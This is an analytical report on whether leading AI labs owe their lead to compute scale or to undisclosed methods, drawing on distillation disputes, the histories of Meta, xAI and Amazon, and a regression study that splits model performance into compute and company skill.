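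*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that a stronger model's answers help a lab start training a reasoning model but are far from the main cause of Chinese labs' progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that losing access to stronger models would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent labs than for large technology companies with their own data.

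Anthropic's later figures weaken one part of the sceptics' case. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are 80 times the number Lambert called negligible. At his assumed length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 5 to 11 per cent as much text as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Not all of that was training data, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, but the larger labs were not short of examples. Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the number of exchanges, and is the better reason to think that Epoch AI's guess of several times may be too high for the newest models.

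Distillation also passes Epoch AI's test better than the other channels. Leaders distil their own models, and Lambert says Anthropic once used distillation to train a Claude Sonnet that overtook the larger Opus. But a leader must first pay to train the teacher, while a follower pays only for its answers. Western labs with fewer resources benefit too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model.

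### What easy copying implies about the lead

Ideas seem to leave closed labs within months, so a single undisclosed idea is unlikely to explain a lead that has lasted for years. A lab could still keep a lead by finding new methods as fast as the old ones leak. If its methods improve threefold a year, each stays secret for six months, and followers invent nothing themselves, the lab's methods are always half a year ahead, or about 1.7 times better. That puts followers only two and a half months behind overall. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same secrecy puts them three and a half months behind.

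On these assumptions, a tenfold compute gap adds ten months to the lag, so compute accounts for most of the lead that remains after copying. Adding two and a half months for methods and subtracting five to seven for distillation gives a lag of roughly five and a half to eight months, which is within the range evaluators have measured. This match is only weak support for the estimate, because each number is uncertain enough to fit a range of lags.

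Copied answers may still be making up for methods that followers lack, and blocking distillation would help show whether they are. If followers then fell only as far behind as their compute predicts, they must already have had comparable methods. If they fell further behind, they were probably missing some.

Anthropic says its new defences have cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, which looks like the start of such an experiment. But according to sources cited by International Business Times UK, the Chinese labs responded by turning to OpenAI's models, whose defences were looser.

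## Latecomers with money: Meta, xAI, Amazon and others

Chinese labs are short of chips, so their progress shows how far a company can get without scale. Several American companies had chips and money, but they started after OpenAI and had to learn or buy its methods. If scale explains the lead, these companies should have caught up once their data centres were running, but if undisclosed methods explain it, they should have kept trailing.

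Economists call such a comparison a natural experiment, because events rather than researchers determined which companies had the money. This one is crude, since latecomers usually buy chips and hire people in the same year, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But some of these companies spent enough to test the simplest version of the scale explanation, that scale alone accounts for the lead.

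Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each lab's chips into H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The count includes chips that serve customers, so it overstates the computing power that a lab with a popular product has for training.

### Three labs with similar numbers of chips

At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's central estimates were 248,000 H100e for Meta's AI division, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had about 384,000 and Google DeepMind about 420,000. The figure for xAI is fairly firm because the company has said how many chips it installed. Meta's could be from 124,000 to 480,000 because the company doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between language models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

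If scale explained which labs lead, Meta, Anthropic and xAI should have produced models of about the same quality in 2025. Even a twofold error in one of the compute estimates would put a lab only three months ahead or behind, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Anthropic stayed among the leaders and xAI joined them, but Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, and Meta never released the largest version.

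### xAI reaches the top and slips back

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company trained Grok 2 on 20,000 rented H100s. By September 2024 it had 100,000 chips running at Colossus, its own data centre near Memphis, and by February 2025 about 200,000. Epoch AI estimates xAI's capital spending on Colossus in 2024 at $6 billion.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) placed xAI beside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the top of its index. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic 1,503 points and xAI 1,495 on Arena, which uses people's votes to rate models on a chess-style scale. The 8-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model over xAI's about 51% of the time.

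xAI went from nothing to the top group in about two years, which is the best evidence among these cases that money can buy parity. But it may have paid a lot more than the leaders for the same result. If Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, is right, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to end up in about the same place. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size as well.

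xAI also copied. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business site's digest of press reports, says that xAI spent months training its coding model on Claude's outputs. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and a reseller until mid-May 2026.

By July 2026 xAI had fallen behind again. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54, against 60 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.4 had reached 51 in early March, so xAI was at most about four months behind. xAI's compute tripled in 2025, to 635,000 H100e, while Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold, to 1.19 million. That difference could explain most of the gap, since a lab with slightly more than half the leader's compute should trail by just under three months.

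Staff losses may also explain some of it. According to Huxiu, eight co-founders had left, and the team that trains models on text had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than 5 in a year. The coding project had gone through at least four leaders in a few months, and someone had deleted important training data by mistake. Problems like these would make it hard for a company to use its chips well, whatever it knew about training.

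Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and in May SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the original site, to Anthropic. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month, which also covers part of a second site, Colossus 2. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 more chips, starting in October. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, SpaceX was making more than half its money this way by late November, and Musk had warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI.

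One reason for the rental is that xAI found the first site hard to use. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes this to the mixture of chip types. In training, thousands of chips each process part of the same batch and then combine their results, so the newer chips have to wait for the older ones. Serving customers avoids most of the problem because a small group of matching chips can answer each request. In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays in the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centres.

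This can't be the whole explanation, because xAI had trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks three factors probably played a part. SpaceX wanted to show more revenue before selling shares to the public, Anthropic was desperate for capacity, and SpaceX is good at building data centres.

The price supports the second suggestion. If Google's chips amount to 280,000 H100e, as Epoch AI assumes, Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for each, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts in August 2025. But Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to relieve limits on paying users, so its willingness to pay mostly reflects demand for Claude and doesn't show that Anthropic could train a better model than xAI on the same chips.

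### Meta's failure and its hiring campaign

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier. Late that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said it would use to train its next models. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in the Arena rankings and released a different one. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* links the resulting controversy to Meta's decision to stop relying on open models.

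Llama 4 is a less clear case of ample compute without the right methods than it appears, because Meta did not put its full compute into the models it released. Meta trained Maverick, the stronger of the two, with 17 billion active parameters on about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds of what DeepSeek had used for V3. Meta trained Behemoth, a far larger model that it held back, on 32,000 H100s, a third of its new cluster. Behemoth is the better test of whether compute was enough, but nobody outside Meta can run it.

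Meta then turned to recruiting. It paid about $15 billion for just under half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg promised the division more compute per researcher than any competitor had. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, and Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported in July that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted about $250 million.

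Such offers are small compared with the cost of chips, so they don't necessarily show that Meta was buying secrets. Deitke's pay comes to about $62 million a year. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 3,600 H100s, or 0.4 per cent of the 996,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta's lab was using at the end of 2025. A researcher who made the lab's compute 0.4 per cent more effective would therefore be worth the money, even without knowing an important secret. That gain equals half a day of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

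The Scale AI deal is harder to explain this way, because the $15 billion Meta spent would have rented about 860,000 H100s for a year. Meta got Wang and a large stake in a data company, but it must still have thought it lacked something other than chips.

Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis gave the updated Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 51, nine points behind Claude Fable 5 and level with GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, a company with far less money than Meta. The first closed model to reach that score had done so about four months earlier.

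Meta's position by the autumn depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models on the documents they produce for office work, lists Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 points and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, a gap within the margin of error of about 25 points. On the rebuilt Intelligence Index, which is harder to train for, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44. Later in November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Meta trailed by nine points on the Intelligence Index in July and by 21 in November, but those scores come from different versions of the index, so they don't show that Meta fell back.

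### Amazon and Microsoft backed other labs

Amazon and Microsoft are among the five American companies that own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Neither has a leading model of its own, but both rent out much of their computing power, and each has a large stake in a leading lab.

Amazon launched its first Nova models in December 2024. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) counted Amazon among the companies that had moved near the frontier, though not among the five leading American labs. Nova 2 followed a year later. *Amazon Steps Forward* reported that in Amazon's own tests, Nova 2 Pro matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. But a company has an advantage when it chooses its own tests, as the range of lags for GLM-5.2 showed.

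Amazon had deployed more than 500,000 of its own Trainium chips for Anthropic and planned to have a million serving it by the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Rises On New Chip Debut Aimed At Nvidia And Google*. Because Amazon gave its largest known cluster to a lab that already had a leading model, its own Nova models don't show what it could have done with its full resources.

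Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's reorganised group, said the company had gone quiet while it retooled (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). In December 2026 the group released Ergo, which it had built in about six months. On a coding test run by Amazon, Ergo scored 74.2 per cent, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9 (Business Today, *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*). On another of Amazon's tests, Ergo beat Kimi but trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

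Raschka, who is outside Amazon, compared the models on the Progress Index, which allows comparison across time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method CAISI also uses. The scores were 323 for Ergo, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Ergo's 175-day lag is respectable for six months' work, and published methods probably helped. Ergo is a mixture of experts with 55 billion active parameters, close to the 49 billion in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its size suggests that Amazon followed a known design at moderate cost and didn't try to outspend the leaders. Ergo is therefore weaker evidence against the scale explanation than Amazon's wealth makes it seem.

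Microsoft is an even weaker test because it had the money but for years put little of it into training its own large models. It could sell OpenAI's models, and until the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, it was not free to pursue the most advanced systems independently. It trained MAI-1-preview, its first large in-house model, on about 15,000 H100s, fewer than xAI had used for Grok 2. TechTalks judges Microsoft's best MAI models to be short of the frontier and suggests that they may serve as cheaper substitutes for other companies' models.

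### Skilled staff with few chips

Mistral, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have founders from leading labs but less money than Meta, xAI or Amazon. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 with several former colleagues. If a few people could take a leading lab's methods with them, and those methods were enough, these companies should be near the frontier.

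Artificial Analysis listed Mistral among the companies near the frontier in early 2025. On the rebuilt index of November 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 26, according to Raschka (2026). It did best on office work (40.6) and worst on science (13). Meta's Muse Ember, a small model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens, scored 36 overall.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20, but it is deliberately small, and Artificial Analysis found it among the best models for its number of active parameters. Thinking Machines may be very good at training and still not have a frontier model. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has disclosed too little for a comparison.

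Scale could explain Mistral's decline if its spending has grown more slowly than the leaders'. But Moonshot is also short of chips, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the same index, 21 points above Mistral. Their shared lack of scale can't explain that gap. Moonshot may have better methods or more compute than Mistral, or may have gained more from distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse it of.

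### The same results, read both ways

The table gives compute in millions of H100e and uses a dash where there is no comparable figure. The best score was 60 in July 2026 and 65 in November, on the rebuilt index. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Company | Entered | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Rebuilt index, Nov 2026 | Other distance from the best |
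|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 0.38 | 1.74 | 59 | Second place | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 50 or below | Led until mid-November | 9 Arena points, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 60 | 65 | Led Arena, March 2026 |
| Meta | 2023 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 51 | 44 | 71 days, July 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 54 | – | 8 Arena points, March 2026 |
| Amazon | 2024 | – | – | – | – | 175 days, December 2026 |
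| Microsoft | 2025 | – | – | – | – | Short of the frontier |
| Moonshot | 2023 | – | – | 57 | 47 | 64 days, November 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | – | – | – | 26 | – |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | – | – | – | 20 (small model) | – |

Scores from July 2026 give some support to the view that methods explain the lead. Of the five labs whose compute Epoch AI estimates, Google DeepMind had the second most at the end of 2025 but the lowest score in July. Anthropic had two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and scored one point higher. Moonshot scored higher than both Meta and xAI. Across the five labs, the rank correlation between compute and score is only 0.1, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship.

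The November rankings fit the view that scale explains the lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the rebuilt index, and on 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place. The three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 then held the first three places. Meta, which had the next most compute, was well behind them, and Mistral was much further back.

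A few releases changed the order of labs within four months, so their ranking on any one date is poor evidence for either explanation. The scale explanation holds up better over a longer period. Every lab that had at least 200,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 has since had a model within ten points of the best, while Mistral, despite its founders' experience, dropped out of contention. But labs with similar compute got different results in 2025, and scale alone doesn't explain Llama 4 or Kimi K3.

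### Whether chips or people rescued Meta

Meta's return in 2026 followed both a large increase in compute and a wave of hiring, so its timing fits either explanation. Meta's compute grew about fourfold during 2025, while the combined compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic grew about 4.5-fold. This slightly favors hiring, because if Meta caught up without gaining on them in compute, something else must have changed, and the new staff are the obvious candidate.

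Uncertainty about the size of Meta's fleet in 2024 weakens this argument. If the true figure was 124,000, Meta's compute grew eightfold. Meta may also have put a larger share of its chips into training, and the share used for Maverick was small enough to leave plenty of room for an increase.

It is also unclear how much Meta gained from its hiring campaign. Meta trailed by 71 days in July 2024 and by about four months two years later. These figures come from different indexes, but they suggest that the hiring only returned Meta to roughly its position before Llama 4. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the results of the campaign an open question.

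Meta could measure what Muse Spark's new methods added by training a model with Llama 4's recipe and Muse Spark's compute, then comparing the two models. Outsiders could attempt a cruder comparison if Meta still published parameter and token counts, as it did for Llama 4, but it stopped when it closed its models.

Researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta took their knowledge with them, but OpenAI kept it too. Hiring can therefore help the follower without setting back the leader. OpenAI was still within a point of the top of the index a year later, but that doesn't show that the researchers who left knew little.

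### Other reasons to distrust the comparison

Latecomers could build on earlier labs' work. Anyone who entered after December 2024 could read DeepSeek's report on V3, and anyone with an account could collect a closed model's answers. xAI's success in 2025 and Ergo's in 2026 could therefore reflect money spent on methods that others had already paid to discover. But a method is harder to use than to read about. Meta adopted a mixture of experts for Llama 4 after DeepSeek had shown how well it could work, and the model still disappointed.

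Management is another factor, separate from both undisclosed methods and scale. A lab can have good methods and plenty of chips and still lose a year to quarrels, changes of leader or a bad decision about model size. xAI's chip fleet grew while its staff left. Amazon had chips for years but produced Ergo only after a reorganisation. If such problems are common in companies that enter late and grow fast, latecomers will do worse than expected from their compute, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that they lack a secret method.

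Classifying labs by how well they did also biases the comparison. Meta and xAI count as latecomers because they haven't stayed at the top. Anthropic started six years after OpenAI, with former OpenAI staff among its founders, but counts as a leader because it succeeded. It spent just $433 million on compute in 2023, compared with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. If it had failed, it would be an example, like Mistral, of a lab with skilled people but too few chips.

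Anthropic's history also shows why the effects of methods and scale are hard to separate. Investors gave it more money as its models improved, and it spent the money on compute for the next models. By the time anyone could measure its fleet, its early methods had already contributed to its scale.

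## Statistical studies that split performance into compute and company skill

Company histories like Anthropic's can't separate the effect of methods from the effect of scale, because these companies gained money and methods at the same time. With a large enough sample, researchers can compare models that used the same amount of compute and see whose score higher. Mertens and colleagues did this in February 2026 for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some companies have an advantage that compute doesn't explain, but that it adds little to the performance of the best models.

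### The regression

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. A percentage can't rise above 100, so they converted each score *y* into log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which can take any value. A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 75 per cent becomes 1.1. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

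All models from the same period have the same period effect, which captures progress that all developers shared. There are three periods, each nine months to a year long. All of a company's models have the same developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call secret sauce. The remainder is specific to each model.

The estimated β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

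Most of the scores came from the open-weight model leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sample of 809 is less varied than it looks, because 770 of the leaderboard's models derive from only 211 base models. A model adapted from Llama, for example, is credited with Llama's compute.

### Converting an effect into compute

A developer effect can be restated as the extra compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. If an effect ν is worth as much as multiplying compute by *M*, then β × log₁₀(*M*) = ν, which gives

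*M* = 10^(ν/β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10 to that power is 2.3. DeepSeek's models therefore score as if they had 2.3 times the compute of the baseline, a small developer's models. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives an exponent of 1.78 and a factor of about 60.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
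| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |

For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard error is almost as large as the estimated effect, so the data can't rule out that these labs are no more efficient than small developers. The 95 per cent interval for OpenAI's factor runs from about 0.2 to 550. The estimates are probably this imprecise because nearly all of the three labs' models are very large. The labs' estimated effects depend on whether a line fitted mostly to smaller models still holds for the largest ones. The regression gives clear evidence of company skill at Microsoft and Nvidia, but hardly any at three of the labs whose lead is in dispute.

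By the same conversion, the last period's effect of 0.692 is a factor of 7.5, so a developer in late 2024 needed 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to reach the same score. That is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the lower estimates of efficiency growth. But the middle period's effect is slightly larger, at 0.702. Taken literally, this means that developers made no shared progress between early 2024 and early 2025, which is hard to believe.

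Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from experimentation and specialisation, but it also includes any error in the models' compute figures.

### Large differences in skill, small effect at the frontier

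Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the differences in score among the factors. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and measures each factor's average improvement to the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, developers explain 14 per cent, and shared progress explains about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent is particular to individual models. The main estimates for developers range from 14 to 18 per cent, but the figure reaches 34 per cent when the sample contains only models of similar size from major developers. Compute varies less in such a sample, so it explains less of the variation in score.

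At the frontier, they compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's skill +0.3. The remainder was −1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute. Compute alone could account for the whole rise. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold, much more than a company's factor of 10 or even 60.

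The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from a related calculation, in which compute's share of the top model's score rose from 77 to 88 per cent. That calculation is less reliable than the comparison of the two models because compute enters the equation as a logarithm, whose value depends on the unit. Counting compute in thousands of FLOP would lower the compute term by 2.4 and raise the constant to match. The predictions would stay the same, but compute's share of the score would change. In the comparison, the choice of unit cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

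Skill matters much more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest major-developer model to score at least 15 per cent used 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the sample, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Company skill and shared progress contributed about equally to it. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest developer effects without leading the frontier, so the skill measured seems to be mainly the ability to get high scores from small models.

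The frontier comparison starts with Llama 2, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2. Much of the 5,000-fold growth therefore comes from this choice of starting point.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

The compute figures for the leading closed models are less reliable. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues took their figures for these models from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by Alan D. Thompson (not Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study). He starts from an estimate of a model's parameter count and assumes a ratio of tokens to parameters. This gives 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷) for GPT-4.5, eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists.

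OpenAI seems unlikely to have done so much computing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even if 100,000 H100s had run nonstop at full 8-bit speed for 165 days, the total would be 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations. At a realistic 40 per cent of 16-bit speed, Epoch's ranges give roughly 1 to 6 × 10²⁶. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives a similar estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ for 100,000 H100s over three months.

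The table recalculates the share of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 that compute explains. The right-hand column uses the β that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger half of major developers' models. That β is only 0.467, so extra compute improved performance less among those models.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Share of the gain, β = 0.789 (all models) | Share of the gain, β = 0.467 (larger models) |
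|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the study | 115% | 68% |
| 3 × 10²⁶, from the number of chips | 80% | 47% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵, Epoch AI's inference from test scores | 59% | 35% |

The bottom row is probably too low. Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark results, which makes it circular evidence, and by September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4. The right-hand column may also be too low, because overstating the compute of the best models makes the fitted line too flat. Compute was still the largest single factor under most of these assumptions, but a share of between half and four-fifths is easier to defend than 80 to 90 per cent.

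The study also overcounts compute for mixture-of-experts models. Its figure for DeepSeek's V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the formula gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters would give one-eighteenth of that. According to a warning on Thompson's site, total and active parameters can differ by a factor of ten.

This error makes DeepSeek look less skilled than it is. It may also explain why shared progress seems to stop in 2024, if many of the newer models were mixtures of experts whose compute the study overstated.

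Among the larger models, OpenAI's effect exceeds DeepSeek's by 0.292, which at a β of 0.467 is a 4.2-fold advantage in efficiency. An 18-fold overcount of V3's compute would more than cancel that advantage.

### GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3 at the same date

Mertens and colleagues explained how the frontier moved over two years, not why closed labs lead followers at any one time. Their data can help with the second question because they include V3 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released only two months after V3. V3 scored 73.2 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6, a difference of 0.70 in log-odds. If GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it had about 90 times V3's compute. That should have given it a lead of 1.5 in log-odds with the β for all models, or 0.9 with the β for larger ones.

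Both predictions are larger than the actual gap of 0.7. Even with Epoch AI's low figure for GPT-4.5 and the smaller β, compute predicts a gap of 0.6. So compute can explain nearly all of OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek in models without reasoning training, which leaves little for better methods to explain. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one exam, and V3 may have learned something from text that closed models wrote. But it supports the scale explanation more directly than the study's own frontier figure does.

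### What counts as company skill

The developer effect covers everything that makes a company's models better or worse than their compute predicts, including its data, which may be a large part of the effect. It also includes compute that the company spent on other models. For example, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning, or removing parts of, a larger trained network, its own Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters.

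Minitron has 4.19 billion parameters, so the study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to about 100 billion training tokens. That is less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V3, and it can only cover the retraining after Nvidia pruned Minitron from a larger parent model. If Nvidia had trained the parent on just a trillion tokens, that would have taken 37 times as much compute as the study counts for Minitron. A competitor with 10^21.4 FLOP and Nvidia's pruning method, but no parent model, couldn't have made Minitron. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in "secret sauce", so leaving out the parent's compute fits their definition, but much of the skill they measure here is compute used to train the parent.

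The same is true of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. GPT-4.5's final training run would have cost at most $1.2 billion, using the top of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price. If the rest paid for experiments that made OpenAI's recipe more efficient, the regression attributes the improvement to skill rather than spending. Leaving out research compute makes scale look less important than it is, whereas the inflated figure for GPT-4.5 makes it look more important.

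A fixed developer effect also captures a permanent advantage better than a temporary one. If a lab kept a valuable method to itself for six months, the regression would attribute most of the gain to the remainder for one or two models, and then to shared progress once rivals learned the method. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may include company innovations that change over time. Methods seem to leak within months, so the developer effects could be small even if undisclosed methods mattered a great deal while they stayed secret.

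### The checks that Mertens and colleagues ran

They tried other versions of the log-odds curve, measured time in quarters and months instead of three periods, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of main developers. The results barely changed. They also repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share of the top score fell slightly to 73 to 75 per cent. Shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread between one company's models to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

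They also tested whether β rose over time, as it would if newer methods made extra compute more productive. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error on the change was 0.19, so the rise could be chance. The test therefore leaves open whether better methods help more at scale, and a 25% rise in β would matter to anyone planning a large training run.

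These checks vary the equation but keep the same compute figures. The check that bears on the main weakness leaves out the LifeArchitect estimates, so V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model. Its published table has an error, because the parts add up to 1.2 but the total is given as 2.5, while the two scores imply 1.8. Compute contributes 1.5, about four-fifths of 1.8, but that result depends on the overcount of V3's compute. With V3's active parameters and the same β, compute contributes only 0.5, or about a quarter. That share is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample would also change β, but this check doesn't support the claim of 80 to 90 per cent.

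### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data doesn't include the compute they use when answering. When the researchers added these models back, the Shapley shares stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the biggest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out, so it covers the period when OpenAI and others were mainly making models bigger.

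Five months later OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI thinks the reason was post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from text. Labs used to use about 100 times as much compute for learning from text as for post-training. The reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024 let them use roughly a tenth as much compute for learning from text and get the same performance.

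Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to train on text and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model could perform as well with $20 million of text training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

GPT-5 and other models are evidence against the claim that the biggest training run makes the best model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute. With a β of 0.789, a threefold increase would raise a score of 50 per cent to only 59 per cent. Meta's Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, but didn't clearly beat the best competing models.

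GPT-4.5 was a disappointment in some respects. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* judges GPT-4.5 more favourably. It used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much performance should improve with compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. On that view, pre-training still improved with scale, but post-training had become a much cheaper way to get better performance. Scale was not the only change in GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* credited new work on architecture and optimisation as well as more compute and data.

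OpenAI still needed a lot of compute even with post-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI post-trained a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments to do the same with a larger one. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had worked out how.

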